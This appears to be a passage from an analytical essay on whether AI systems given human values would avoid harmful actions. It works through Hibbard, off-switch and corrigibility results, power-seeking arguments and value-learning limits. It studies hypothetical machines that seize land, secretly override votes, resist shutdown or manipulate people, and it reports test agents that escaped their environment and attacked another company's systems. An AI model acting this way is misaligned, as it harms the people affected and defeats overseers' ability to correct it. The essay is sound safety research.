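The adviser might live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted that this would help, because the adviser could judge a life one way while living it and another way when remembering it alongside the others. The theory then needs a reason to trust one judgement over the other. He also pointed out that an adviser used to perfect knowledge might see an ordinary life as we see life after a severe brain injury, and decide that the person would be better off dead.

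Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), questioned the adviser's authority. What people can appreciate in a way of life depends on their temperament and abilities. To understand fully what a politician enjoys about a crowd, a shy man might have to stop being shy. After thousands of such changes, the adviser may have little in common with him, and it is then unclear why he should accept the adviser's preferences as an account of his own good.

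Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson address these objections in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), which considers extrapolating a single person's volition. They argue that the philosophers were trying to define what makes something good, whereas CEV is a way of finding out what is good. A definition fails if it relies on an impossible adviser, but CEV may still give useful answers even if it is imperfect. They suggest a version modelled on Bostrom's parliament, in which many extrapolated versions of a person negotiate, so that the machine does not have to fit every experience into one mind.

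This answers Sobel's example well, since one delegate can know the Amish life and another the life outside it. It answers Rosati's objection less well. If the shy man has no reason to obey one version of himself who has become a stranger to him, he may have no more reason to obey a hundred. Someone must also decide which versions of him get a seat. A parliament with ninety delegates who overcame their shyness and ten who kept it will probably advise him to go into politics. If the numbers are reversed, it will probably advise him to stay at home.

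## Would an AI with human values avoid the actions people dislike?

Even if researchers overcame these difficulties and gave a machine an accurate account of what people value, the machine would still have to choose how to pursue its goals. The proposals assume that it would not choose methods people dislike. Hibbard gives the most explicit argument for this.

Hibbard worries about much more than machines seizing land or computers. His book lists things people do to survive and reproduce, such as learning other people's secrets, misleading them, and controlling them without seeming to, and he expects an advanced machine to find many of these useful too. A program he wrote in 1980 to play the board game Othello improved greatly once he had it count the moves open to it and subtract the moves open to its opponent. Its opponents often had only one or two legal moves, and nobody in his university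 department could beat it. A machine that everyone relied on for information could narrow people's choices in a similar way, by not mentioning the options it didn't want them to take.

People often welcome other useful means, such as scientific discovery. Hibbard thinks the harmful means are too numerous and subtle for designers to forbid one by one, so he relies on the utility function to rule them out.

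### The argument and its premises

His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The utility function is the machine's whole motivation.
2. The machine chooses an instrumental action only if the action raises expected utility.
3. An action that harms people lowers a utility function built on their values.
4. Therefore the machine will not choose an instrumental action that harms people.

The first premise is true by definition for Hibbard's agents, which have no drives apart from their utility function. A real machine may not fit the definition, since training could give it habits that no utility function describes.

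The second premise also follows from the definition, as long as "raises" means raises compared with the machine's other options. The machine picks the best option available, which may still leave people worse off than they are now. If a flood is about to destroy a town and the machine can save it only by diverting the water towards a farm, it will harm the farmer, which fits most people's values.

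The third premise is the doubtful one. Harming people lowers the part of the utility function that concerns the harm, but the same action may raise another part by more. In his 2012 paper, Hibbard considers a utility function that rises with people's health and well-being, and concludes that it will never motivate an action that reduces them. This follows if the function counts nothing else and measures everyone's well-being as a single total. If it also counts knowledge or beauty, a large enough gain in either could outweigh a loss of health.

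The premise therefore holds only if the machine's values are accurate, its predictions are accurate, and no gain is large enough to outweigh the harm or the risk of it. Hibbard states the first two conditions in his book and assumes that his agent will meet them, because the machines he worries about predict the world better than people do.

People have human values and still rob one another, so a machine with human values might also do things people dislike. The strength of this objection depends on how the machine is based on human values. Suppose a thief would gain 5 units of well-being from a theft and the victim would lose 8. If the thief gives the victim's loss a tenth of the weight of his own gain, he scores the theft at 5 − 0.8 = 4.2 and steals. A machine that counts both people equally scores it at 5 − 8 = −3 and does not steal. The objection is therefore serious for a machine that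 copies one person's motives, but has less force against Hibbard's second design or CEV, which draw on everyone's values. Waser has more reason to worry about it because he wants a fairly humanlike machine, and he adds guilt and shame to restrain it.

### A worked example

A hypothetical machine manages research for a region. The people there care about scientific progress and their own welfare, with true weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The machine can stay within the bounds people have set, seize their land for laboratories, or override a public vote against a medical scheme that would make them healthier. The last column of the table gives the utilities for a machine that has learned the two weights in reverse.

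| Action | Progress | Welfare | Utility with true weights | Utility with weights reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within bounds | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Seize land | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Override the vote | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Override the vote, if people resent it | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.575 |

With the true weights, seizing land scores far lower than staying within bounds, which fits Hibbard's argument. But if the learned weight on progress is above about 0.54, seizure scores higher. A wrong prediction can have the same effect. If the machine has the true weights but expects the people it evicts to settle happily elsewhere, it might predict a welfare of 0.6 instead of 0.1. Seizure then scores 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72, so the machine prefers it to staying within bounds.

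Overriding the vote is a harder case because the machine makes no mistake about what people value or what the scheme would do. With the true weights, overriding scores 0.78, more than any other action. If the machine predicts that people's resentment will lower their welfare by 0.15, the score falls to 0.675, which is 0.005 below the score for respecting the vote, so it respects the vote. If it predicts a drop of only 0.1, overriding scores 0.71 and the machine overrides the vote.

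Resentment is also a poor safeguard because people can't resent what they don't know about. Hibbard lists keeping secrets as a useful means, and a machine that hid the override would get the full 0.78. To prevent this, its utility function must include people's wish to have a say, even if they never find out that the machine ignored them. Hibbard's second design may miss this wish, because a modelled person who visits the future briefly might not learn that there had been a vote.

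The example shows that the assumption can be false if people's objections at the time also count as dislike. A defender could reply that people don't really dislike the override, since they are better off on balance. But if "dislike" just means "give a lower total score", the assumption is true of any machine with accurate values and predictions, so it doesn't help us predict which actions such a machine would take.

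### Extinction and the large majority

Hibbard draws a stronger conclusion about the acting agent in his 2012 design. He writes that "every sane human assigns nearly minimal value to human extinction", so the agent's utility function, which combines people's ratings, does too. Since the agent acts only to increase utility, he concludes that none of its unintended instrumental actions will cause extinction. He adds that, for similar reasons, none will be actions that a large majority of people abhor.

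The inference is sound for an agent that knows an action would kill everyone and has a better alternative. It is weaker when extinction is only a risk, because no rating can go below 0. Suppose people would rate their future at 0.60 if nothing changed. The agent could develop a technology that would raise the rating to 0.70 but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. The expected rating with the technology is 0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.693, which is higher than 0.60, so the agent develops it. It would still develop it if the risk were 14 per cent.

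Many people would refuse that gamble, and a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function would reflect their refusal because it represents preferences among gambles. If someone refuses a 1 per cent risk of extinction in exchange for this improvement, their utility function must make the gap between extinction and the present more than 99 times as large as the gap between the present and the improved future. Hibbard's agent asks people to rate one future at a time, so their ratings may not reflect the risks they would accept. The agent could also ask its modelled people about gambles, but Hibbard's formulas do not include this.

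The claim about what a large majority abhors has a different weakness. People rate futures rather than the actions that lead to them. Most people might abhor a secret assassination but still give a high rating to the peaceful country that followed it.

The claim also doesn't rule out harm to a small group. Suppose 100 people all rate their future at 0.6. If the agent takes the land of ten of them, and those ten then rate the future at 0.1 while the other 90 rate it at 0.7, the average rises from 0.6 to 0.64. Hibbard's function *f*, which gives extra weight to people with low ratings, doesn't necessarily prevent this. With *f*(*x*) = *x*(3 − *x*)/2, the average of *f*(*x*) still rises, from 0.72 to about 0.74. Yet taking resources from people is Hibbard's example of what an AI with human values would not do, so his conclusion about his own agent is narrower than the assumption he attributes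 to all the proposals.

### How much the machine must care

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a formal model to show how strong a machine's values must be to keep it from taking resources. The model divides the universe into regions. The machine scores the final state of each region, and its utility is the sum of the scores. The machine can gather resources in one region and spend them in another.

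A machine is indifferent to a region if it gives every possible state of that region the same score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that all its best plans will then include gathering resources there if two conditions hold. The gathering must eventually return more than it uses, as solar panels do when they collect more energy than it took to make them, without using anything the machine needs elsewhere in the meantime. The resources must also let the machine achieve a better result in the other regions than it could without them.

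A further theorem covers a machine that does care about the region. Let *u* be the highest total it can reach in the other regions without extra resources, and *U* a total it can reach there with the resources it gathers. Let Δ be the difference between the scores of the best and worst states of the region it would gather them from. If the gathering pays for itself, all the machine's best plans include gathering resources in that region whenever

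*U* > *u* + Δ

For example, suppose people live in a valley, and the machine can get a utility of 100 from the other regions without the valley's resources and 108 with them. If the condition of the valley changes its utility by at most 5, the machine will use the valley, because leaving it alone would give a total of at most 105. If the condition of the valley makes a difference of 10, the theorem no longer applies and the machine may leave the valley alone. Caring about people a little is therefore not enough, though Goertzel hoped it would be if the machine had enough room elsewhere.

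The physicist Frank Tipler similarly argued that powerful machines would leave people alone because resources are so abundant. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that even if resources are easier to get in space, a machine has a reason to take the Earth's as well, as long as it gains more from them than it uses up in getting them. Each square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day, and people have profited from the Earth with much weaker technology.

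Gathering resources in the theorem's sense need not do harm, since putting solar panels on an empty hillside would count. To show what might happen to people's surroundings, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy universe in which each region is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. The machine can burn a cell, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use one unit to switch a cell between 0 and 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, and 1s in some regions are worth more than in others.

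If the machine gives no weight to the region where people live, it burns all the cells there, or all but one, provided the other regions start with enough 0s for it to change. If it gives the region some weight, it still burns the 0s there or turns them into 1s, leaving at most one 0. It may even burn a 1 that it values. If a 1 is worth 2 in the people's region and 3 elsewhere, burning a 1 in the people's region to create one elsewhere raises the total value by 1. The machine would burn a 0 instead if it could, because that loses no value.

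So the machine interferes with the region whether or not it cares what happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that people's preferences would probably go unsatisfied, because they are complicated and independent of the machine's. The proposals based on human values try to remove that independence. If people in the toy universe also wanted as many 1s as possible in their region, they would not object to the machine changing their 0s. But if they wanted alternating 0s and 1s, a machine that had learned only that they like 1s would ruin the pattern while trying to help.

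In the model, the machine knows exactly what its actions will do and is outside the universe it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model can't show when a machine with limited knowledge would find these plans, or which ones.

### When the values leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person whose utility rises with each of several features of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The person gives a robot a proxy utility function that includes only some of the features.

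Their first theorem is that if the robot's work settles into a final state, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were still above that value, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature it counts. The theorem is a precise version of Soares's warning about optimisers and extreme values, for the case of omitted features.

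Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares may not add up to more than 100. The designers find the first two easier to measure, so the robot maximises only those. Here is one way its work might go, if no feature can fall below 0:

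| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Robot's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The robot does good at first, because the site had too little revenue, and midway through it achieves the highest true value possible. Designers who checked at that point would see a success and might let the robot continue. It would then use up diversity and well-being, leaving the designers worse off than when they started.

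The loss in this example is limited because no feature can fall below 0. If the omitted features can fall far enough, the robot's work will eventually push true utility below any given level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in their second theorem that this is guaranteed exactly when, for every level of utility, the possible states with at least that much utility form a compact set. In this model, that means no feature can rise or fall without limit while utility stays at or above that level.

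The condition does not always hold. Suppose there are two features, utility is their sum, and the only limit on resources is that the sum can't exceed 10. Then an equal gain in one feature can make up for any loss of the other, and leaving one out need not make the person worse off. The theorem applies when such exchanges eventually stop being worthwhile. That seems true of much that people value, since no amount of advertising revenue would make up for the complete loss of a community.

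Hibbard's second design avoids the simplest version of this problem because it has no list of features. Modelled people rate whole futures, so the machine fails to account for something only if they overlook it. That may still happen, as it did with the vote in the earlier example.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can do better by using a proxy that refers to the full state of the world, or by replacing the proxy at regular intervals as the world changes. Stopping the robot midway would also have worked. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists their paper among works that discuss limiting a machine's power to optimise. But all these remedies require a machine that lets people stop it or change its goals.

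### Whether the machine would accept correction

Most people would dislike a machine they can't correct, so whether an AI with human values would resist correction is an important test of the assumption. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a robot whose goal is to serve a person would let her switch it off. The robot is considering an action but isn't sure how good it would be for her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

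They prove that waiting is never worse than the other two choices if the person is rational, meaning that she allows the action exactly when it is not bad for her. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The robot's goal is to get her what she wants, so if she switches it off, it has avoided a mistake. The robot must also understand why she presses the switch. If it treated her choice as a random event, waiting would never be better than the better of the other two choices.

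The land example shows how this could help when a machine has probably learned the wrong values. Suppose the machine must either seize the land or stay within bounds, and gives a 70 per cent probability to the reversed weights and 30 per cent to the true ones. Seizing the land has an expected utility of 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.37 = 0.622, while staying within bounds has 0.7 × 0.52 + 0.3 × 0.68 = 0.568, so without asking, the machine would seize the land. If it expects people to choose by their true values, asking first has an expected utility of 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.68 = 0.715. It therefore asks, people refuse, and it does not seize the land.

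Real people make mistakes, and this weakens the result. If people choose correctly with probability *p* whatever their weights, the machine in the example will ask only when *p* is above about 0.61. If it is 95 per cent sure of the reversed weights, *p* must be above about 0.93. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. They prove that a robot that is certain what a person wants will defer to her only if she is perfectly rational. A later paper, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), proves that when people are not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about their preferences.

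*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that too much uncertainty is also a problem, because a robot that is very unsure what a person wants will keep asking and be of little use to her. Hibbard's acting agent has the opposite problem because it relies on a single model of the world, which removes much of the uncertainty that would give it a reason to ask.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replies that even an uncertain machine may ignore people if its programmers have made a mistake. A machine that learns values follows an instruction to shut down because the instruction is evidence about which actions are good. Carey describes scenarios in which the machine loses this incentive because of errors in the reward function it learns about. In the example of the land, suppose the programmers let the machine consider only weights between 0.6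 and 0.8 for progress. The machine is uncertain about the exact weight, but seizing the land scores higher than staying within bounds at every weight it considers, so it has nothing to gain by asking. If people object anyway, it can only treat their objection as a mistake.

Carey therefore wants machines that obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified part works correctly. The off-switch game depends on getting all of the machine's starting beliefs right. Under the proposals based on human values, then, errors in what the machine has learned may also prevent people from correcting it.

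*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) goes further and argues that a single reward cannot ensure that a machine accepts correction. Its first result concerns machines that maximise the discounted sum of one numerical reward. Their possible actions include one that switches them off, with zero reward from then on, and one that tampers with the reward so that it is permanently higher than anything they could otherwise earn. According to the result, no single reward function can make a machine meet, in every situation of this kind, all five criteria for accepting correction that Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015.

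It proposes instead to give the machine several separate rewards in strict order of priority. The safety rewards limit what the machine may do before it considers its task. If a designer ranked people's consent above progress and welfare, the machine in the earlier example would respect the vote however much good the medical scheme might do. No single utility function can express such a ranking, because the ranking violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition. No chance of more progress, however large, would make up for even a small risk of ignoring people's consent.

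Strict priorities also have a drawback. If avoiding extinction always came first and every action affected the risk slightly, the machine would choose the action that made the risk smallest and never consider anything else. To avoid this, designers would have to decide what level of risk is too small to count, which is another value judgement.

### Would a machine seek power in the first place?

The argument so far assumes that a machine will have reasons to take harmful instrumental actions and that its values must prevent it from doing so. Some recent philosophical work questions this. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds that gathering information is a convergent instrumental goal, and gives some support to the same claim about resources. But to predict what a machine will do without knowing its goals, we need a measure of power that doesn't depend on those goals.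 For one broad measure of this kind, the paper proves that power is instrumentally convergent only in a weak sense, and that two stronger versions of the claim are false.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people often fail to distinguish three claims: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of intelligent agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Only the third claim supports fears of a catastrophe, and it does not follow from the first.

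Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. This is close to Hibbard's reasoning, since other values outweigh the usefulness of the money. It also has the same gap, because Thorstad admits that he might bend his scruples from time to time, and a powerful machine that did so only slightly could still override a vote.

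Thorstad accepts that machines will often have somewhat mistaken values, but he thinks a small error, such as valuing green tea slightly too highly, would not make a machine a threat to humanity. He thinks its values would have to be more dramatically wrong, and he describes two ways this could happen. In "catastrophic underweighting", the machine gives far too little weight to the harm of people losing control. In "rapid swamping", it values some other goal so highly that the amount it could achieve outweighs that harm.

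The reversed weights in the land example are a mild case of underweighting. Swamping can happen even with the true weights if progress has no upper limit. Seizing the land scores 0.37 when progress can't exceed 1, but if seizure could bring progress of 3, it would score 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.97 and beat every other option. Hibbard's limit of 1 on each person's rating prevents this kind of swamping.

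Thorstad also examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They proved that, in certain environments, most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes favour actions that keep more options open, and so favour avoiding shutdown. For example, suppose a machine could end up in any of five states, one of which is being switched off, and each state has a different reward. Across all the ways of assigning those rewards to the states, "off" gets the highest one only a fifth of the time.

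Thorstad objects that we learn little about a machine's actual values by shuffling values. He imagines having the chance to help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Three of the four are crimes, so most ways of shuffling his values would make a crime the most attractive option. It doesn't follow that he is lucky not to be a criminal, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random, just as training doesn't assign a machine's values at random.

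His other main objection is that designers could exploit the theorem by replacing the single "off" state with a "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the machine does nothing except, for example, count sheep. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the environment, so by the same reasoning most machines would go there and stay. If we reply that a sophisticated machine would see that these states are much alike, we can no longer count states to show that it would avoid shutdown. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people may not keep options open, since it leaves the machine with fewer agents to interact with.

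These objections weaken the claim that almost any machine would try to take over. They don't establish that a machine with human values would be safe, because the arguments they address depend little on what the machine values. Thorstad's own reassurance rests on assuming that an advanced machine will be fairly good at learning morality and reasonably well trained. Such a machine would already have roughly the values that these proposals were meant to give it.

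As evidence, he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is a fair reply to the idea that an advanced machine would take every instruction literally, but it is weaker evidence of what a machine would do partway through a long task, when nobody has pointed out that a possible step is wrong.

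In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research reported on AI agents that had taken unauthorised actions during a test by their developer, OpenAI. The agents had been given tasks that were, by mistake, impossible to complete legitimately. Hundreds of agents broke out of their test environment and attacked another company's systems, and METR thought their main motive was to find out how the test would score them. The agents also worked to improve their internet access, apparently because it might be useful later. These instrumental actions, which OpenAI did not intend, show that the danger isn't confined to idealised agents. But they don't directly test Hibbard's assumption, because nobody had shown that the agents held human values. To test it, researchers would need independent evidence of an agent's values before giving it a chance to gain by harming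 people. Otherwise, a defender of the assumption could explain any harmful action by saying that the agent's values weren't human.

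## Can a machine learn human values accurately enough?

Under Hibbard's argument, people are safe only if the machine accurately knows what they value. From April to July 2012, he and Muehlhauser debated in writing how hard it would be to give a machine that knowledge. Muehlhauser and a colleague, Anna Salamon, had stressed the difficulty in a paper, and Hibbard thought they were too pessimistic. People learn what others value by spending a long time close to them, so he expected machines much more intelligent than people to learn it too. He said that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity's existence would be intelligent enough to learn human values.

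Muehlhauser mostly accepted this, assuming there are coherent human values to learn. But he replied that a machine could learn human values without acting on them. Confidence tricksters, for example, know very well what their victims want but use that knowledge to cheat them. He argued that any of billions of possible goals would lead a superintelligence to wipe people out, and that getting the first superintelligence to pursue human values would be like making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant.

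Hibbard and Muehlhauser also disagreed about how accurate the machine would have to be. Hibbard thought every reasonable person gives human extinction the lowest possible value, so a broad range of imperfect methods would still produce a machine that avoided it. Muehlhauser answered that most people think some fates are worse than death, and that many think human extinction would be better than the way things are, at least if it came without much suffering. He cited the philosopher David Benatar's book *Better Never to Have Been*. The machine would also need an accurate definition of a human being. If its definition included frozen embryos, it could keep a freezer full of them and let everyone else die, and humanity would still count as saved. Hibbard withdrew the word "broad" and said the question was how narrow the target is. He had no proof that anyone could hit it, and attributed the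 disagreement to different intuitions.

### The analogy with translation

In his 2012 paper, Hibbard points out that translation programs were not very accurate when they followed rules written by expert linguists, and did better when they learned statistically from large samples of real language. He suggests that statistical methods may be able to learn human values too. This analogy is a good reply to the choice blindness experiments, in which people gave false explanations of their own choices. Most people can't state the grammar of their language either, but they speak it correctly, and a program can learn from what they say.

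The analogy is weaker when it comes to checking the result. Researchers can test a translation program on a hundred sentences it hasn't seen by comparing its translations with human ones. They can also test whether a machine predicts a hundred of a woman's decisions that it hasn't seen. But if it correctly predicts that she will light another cigarette, that doesn't show whether she values smoking or merely can't stop. Nor can the researchers settle the matter by asking everyone else. A word means what nearly all speakers of the language use it to mean, but nearly everyone in a society may be wrong about slavery.

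As with the smile-recogniser, mistakes also matter more in a learned utility function than in a translation program. Users will seldom notice if a translation program gets one sentence in 10,000 badly wrong. But if a utility function badly overrates one plan in 10,000, a machine that compares a million plans will come across about 100 such plans and will probably choose one.

Soares describes how learned values can also fail if the machine's model of the world changes after it has learned them. In his example, programmers want a machine to make diamond, so they label possible outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The machine then discovers a better physics, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. If it can't find any carbon atoms in its new model, it will be indifferent between nearly all outcomes, and its behaviour will depend on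 the tiny chance that fundamental carbon atoms exist somewhere. The same could happen with "person", which is much harder to define than "diamond".

The machine could ask its programmers about anything its examples leave unclear, but it would need to identify which questions are worth asking. Soares imagines a machine that asks about wind patterns in its first week and differences in elevation in its second, and doesn't ask whether happy people need brains until long after the programmers have lost interest.

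None of this shows that the task is impossible, and at least one of the pessimists later moderated his claims. In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, Sotala (2015) writes that he and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had made a very strong claim about how hard it is to learn values, and that he was no longer sure it was justified. He defended only the weaker claim that human values are harder to "correctly learn and internalize" than most other concepts. This claim covers two tasks, since a machine could learn the values correctly without internalizing them.

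### Dewey's value learners

In 2011 Daniel Dewey addressed both tasks in a paper on learning what to value. He began with machines that learn from rewards. Such a machine aims only at its reward, so it may skip the task, even without tampering with its sensors as the chess machine would. For example, a cleaning robot that gets a point for every bag of dust it collects can empty the bag onto the carpet and sweep the dust up again.

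Muehlhauser and Helm leave such machines out of their argument. They suspect that one might never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware. They instead consider a machine whose utility function scores states of affairs, which raises the question of how it could acquire the right function.

Dewey's answer was to make the machine uncertain about its utility function and have it learn which one is right. It starts with many candidates, each with a probability, and changes the probabilities as evidence comes in. The value of an action *a* is

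*V*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*h* | *a*) · Σ *P*(*U* | *h*) · *U*(*h*)

Here *h* is a history that might follow the action *a*, and *P*(*h* | *a*) is the probability that it does. *U* is a candidate utility function, *P*(*U* | *h*) is the probability the machine would assign to *U* after that history, and *U*(*h*) is the score *U* assigns to *h*. The first sum is over all histories, and the second is over all candidate utility functions.

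*Value learners & wireheading*, an online account of Dewey's agent, uses the example of a drone delivering a sandwich to a man's workplace or his home. Suppose the drone assigns a probability of 0.7 to his wanting it at work and 0.3 to his wanting it at home. Delivering to the right place has a value of 1 and to the wrong place 0, so flying straight to his workplace has an expected value of 0.7 and flying straight to his home 0.3. If the drone phones him first, it will learn where to go, but the delay subtracts 0.1. Phoning has the highest expected value, 0.9, so the drone phones him.

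A drone that earned a point for each delivery in its log could write a false entry and never leave the roof. A false entry would be worth nothing to Dewey's drone under either hypothesis, because the man would still have no sandwich. The drone's uncertainty also gives it a reason to consult him, much like the robot in the off-switch game.

The formula does not determine where the hypotheses come from. If the man is at the gym and the designers listed only his workplace and his home, no phone call will lead the drone to the right place. The formula also does not determine what counts as evidence. Suppose his house is so far away that a correct delivery there is worth only 0.5. An honest call is then worth 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. If the drone can talk him into saying "work", and its rule accepts whatever he says, the call is worth 0.9, so the drone persuades him. This is an example of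 what Armstrong calls motivated value selection, and avoiding it requires a better rule for updating.

The philosopher Steve Petersen discusses the same temptation in *Machines learning values* (2020). In wishful thinking, people adjust their beliefs to suit their desires. Petersen calls the reverse "thinkful wishing", as when someone who can't reach the grapes decides he never wanted them. A machine that can revise its values has a reason to do this whenever some values are easier to satisfy than others.

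Petersen also objects that Dewey's proposal pushes much of the problem back a step. The machine judges candidate utility functions by a fixed standard, which Bostrom calls the "value criterion", and somebody has to supply that standard. In Bostrom's example, the machine must realise the values he has described on a sheet of paper in a sealed envelope. It would have little reason to harm people in the meantime, since those values probably forbid it. But nobody has such a sheet of paper. The designers would have to tell the machine how to recognise human values in the evidence it has, which is mostly what people say and do.

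### What behaviour cannot settle

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour, usually assumes that people choose the best action, apart from random mistakes. But many human mistakes are systematic, and a machine that doesn't allow for them will treat them as preferences.

For example, a man pays £2 for a lottery ticket that returns £1 on average. He may care only about money and believe the average return is £2. He may know the odds and think the excitement is worth £1. Or he may overestimate the average return by 50p and think the excitement is worth 50p. The more he overestimates the return, the less enjoyment is needed to explain the purchase.

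Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how far this problem extends. They divide a person into a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns her wants into actions and contains all her biases. Her policy π, meaning what she would do in every situation, is

π = *p*(*R*)

They assume that the machine already knows π perfectly, so further observation can't help it. It still has one equation with two unknowns, the planner and the reward function. Her behaviour rules out no reward function, because for each one there is a planner that would produce the same behaviour, even if only one that ignores the reward function and always acts as she does.

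If the worst mistake a machine could make would lose a person 100 units of value, then whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits her behaviour puts her loss at 50 units or more.

In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has a full house, kings over tens, and only four tens would beat it. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, and her choice has at least three explanations:

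- She wants money. She goes by the cards, which make four tens unlikely, and expects to win.
- She wants Bob, and hopes to flatter him by letting him win. She goes by his confidence and expects to lose.
- She doesn't care who wins, and calls out of habit.

In this hand, the first two explanations give her exactly opposite goals. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would resolve this in practice, but only because people already assume a great deal about how other people think.

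When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation. They find that three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are among the simplest. In one, the person wants nothing, and the planner contains all her behaviour. In another, she wants to do exactly what she does at each moment. In the third, she wants the opposite and always picks the worst option. Each needs little more than a description of her behaviour, which every explanation must include in some form.

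A realistic explanation must also describe her biases in detail. Suppose this takes 200 extra bits, while an absurd explanation takes ten. If each bit divides an explanation's probability by four, as in Hibbard's learning agent, the machine will rate the absurd one as more probable by a factor of 4 to the power 190. Reversing both her wants and her planner in the realistic explanation also produces one that is almost as simple. It would describe a mother who loves her children and looks after them well as one who hates them and always fails to harm them.

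Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are simple, given a reasonable programming language, but they can't prove their conjecture that the realistic explanation is more complex. To support it, they point out that biases vary in ways nobody can predict from a general principle. Irrelevant numbers, for example, seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and may change their minds when someone argues with them. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour, but they haven't found one.

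Hibbard's second design avoids part of the difficulty. It doesn't need to separate people's wants from their errors, because it only has to predict how they would rate a future. Evidence about behaviour can show whether those predictions are accurate. But the design then treats the rating as what the person values, and no evidence about behaviour can show that this is correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and these judgments often agree. Since the result applies to people too, they must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these **normative assumptions** and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would let a machine work out the rest.

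One such assumption might be that people are usually pleased when they get what they want. If Alice smiles as Bob turns over four tens, this favours the explanation that she wants Bob. That assumption is reasonable, but a machine that relied on it too heavily would repeat the mistake of Hibbard's smile-recogniser, since Alice might just be a good loser. So a designer has to put in some judgements about people by hand, though far fewer than a full list of values would need.

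A machine that learns human values accurately can also be dangerous. Suppose a woman's own choices score 0.5 by her true values, and perfect choices would score 0.8. A machine with this information can gain 0.3 by taking her decisions away from her. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model leaves out self-determination, so the designer would have to make sure that the machine counted it among her values.

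### Would learning its goals make a machine ethical?

Petersen had earlier proposed that a machine which has to learn its goals might arrive at ethical ones without anybody programming them in. His argument, in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), begins with Bostrom's machine that maximises paperclips. Even that goal is too vague to program, so the machine must work out what it means. Otherwise the programmers would have to decide whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody can use because the machine has turned all the paper and people into more clips.

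This leads to a puzzle that Petersen traces to David Hume. To improve a goal, the machine needs a standard to judge it by, but then meeting that standard seems to be its real goal. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard, meaning how well the machine's goals and beliefs fit together. Coherence is enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal in itself. He gives the example of Ebenezer Scrooge, who seems to learn something when he comes to value good cheer above money.

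Petersen gets from coherence to ethics in four steps:

1. A coherent machine's present goals must fit those of its future selves.
2. Software can copy and alter itself, so there is no sharp line between its future selves and other agents that carry on its goals.
3. The same holds in the other direction. The machine's designers are its predecessors, and there is no sharp line between their goals and those of other people.
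4. The machine must therefore find goals that fit everyone's, and doing this is close to ethical reasoning.

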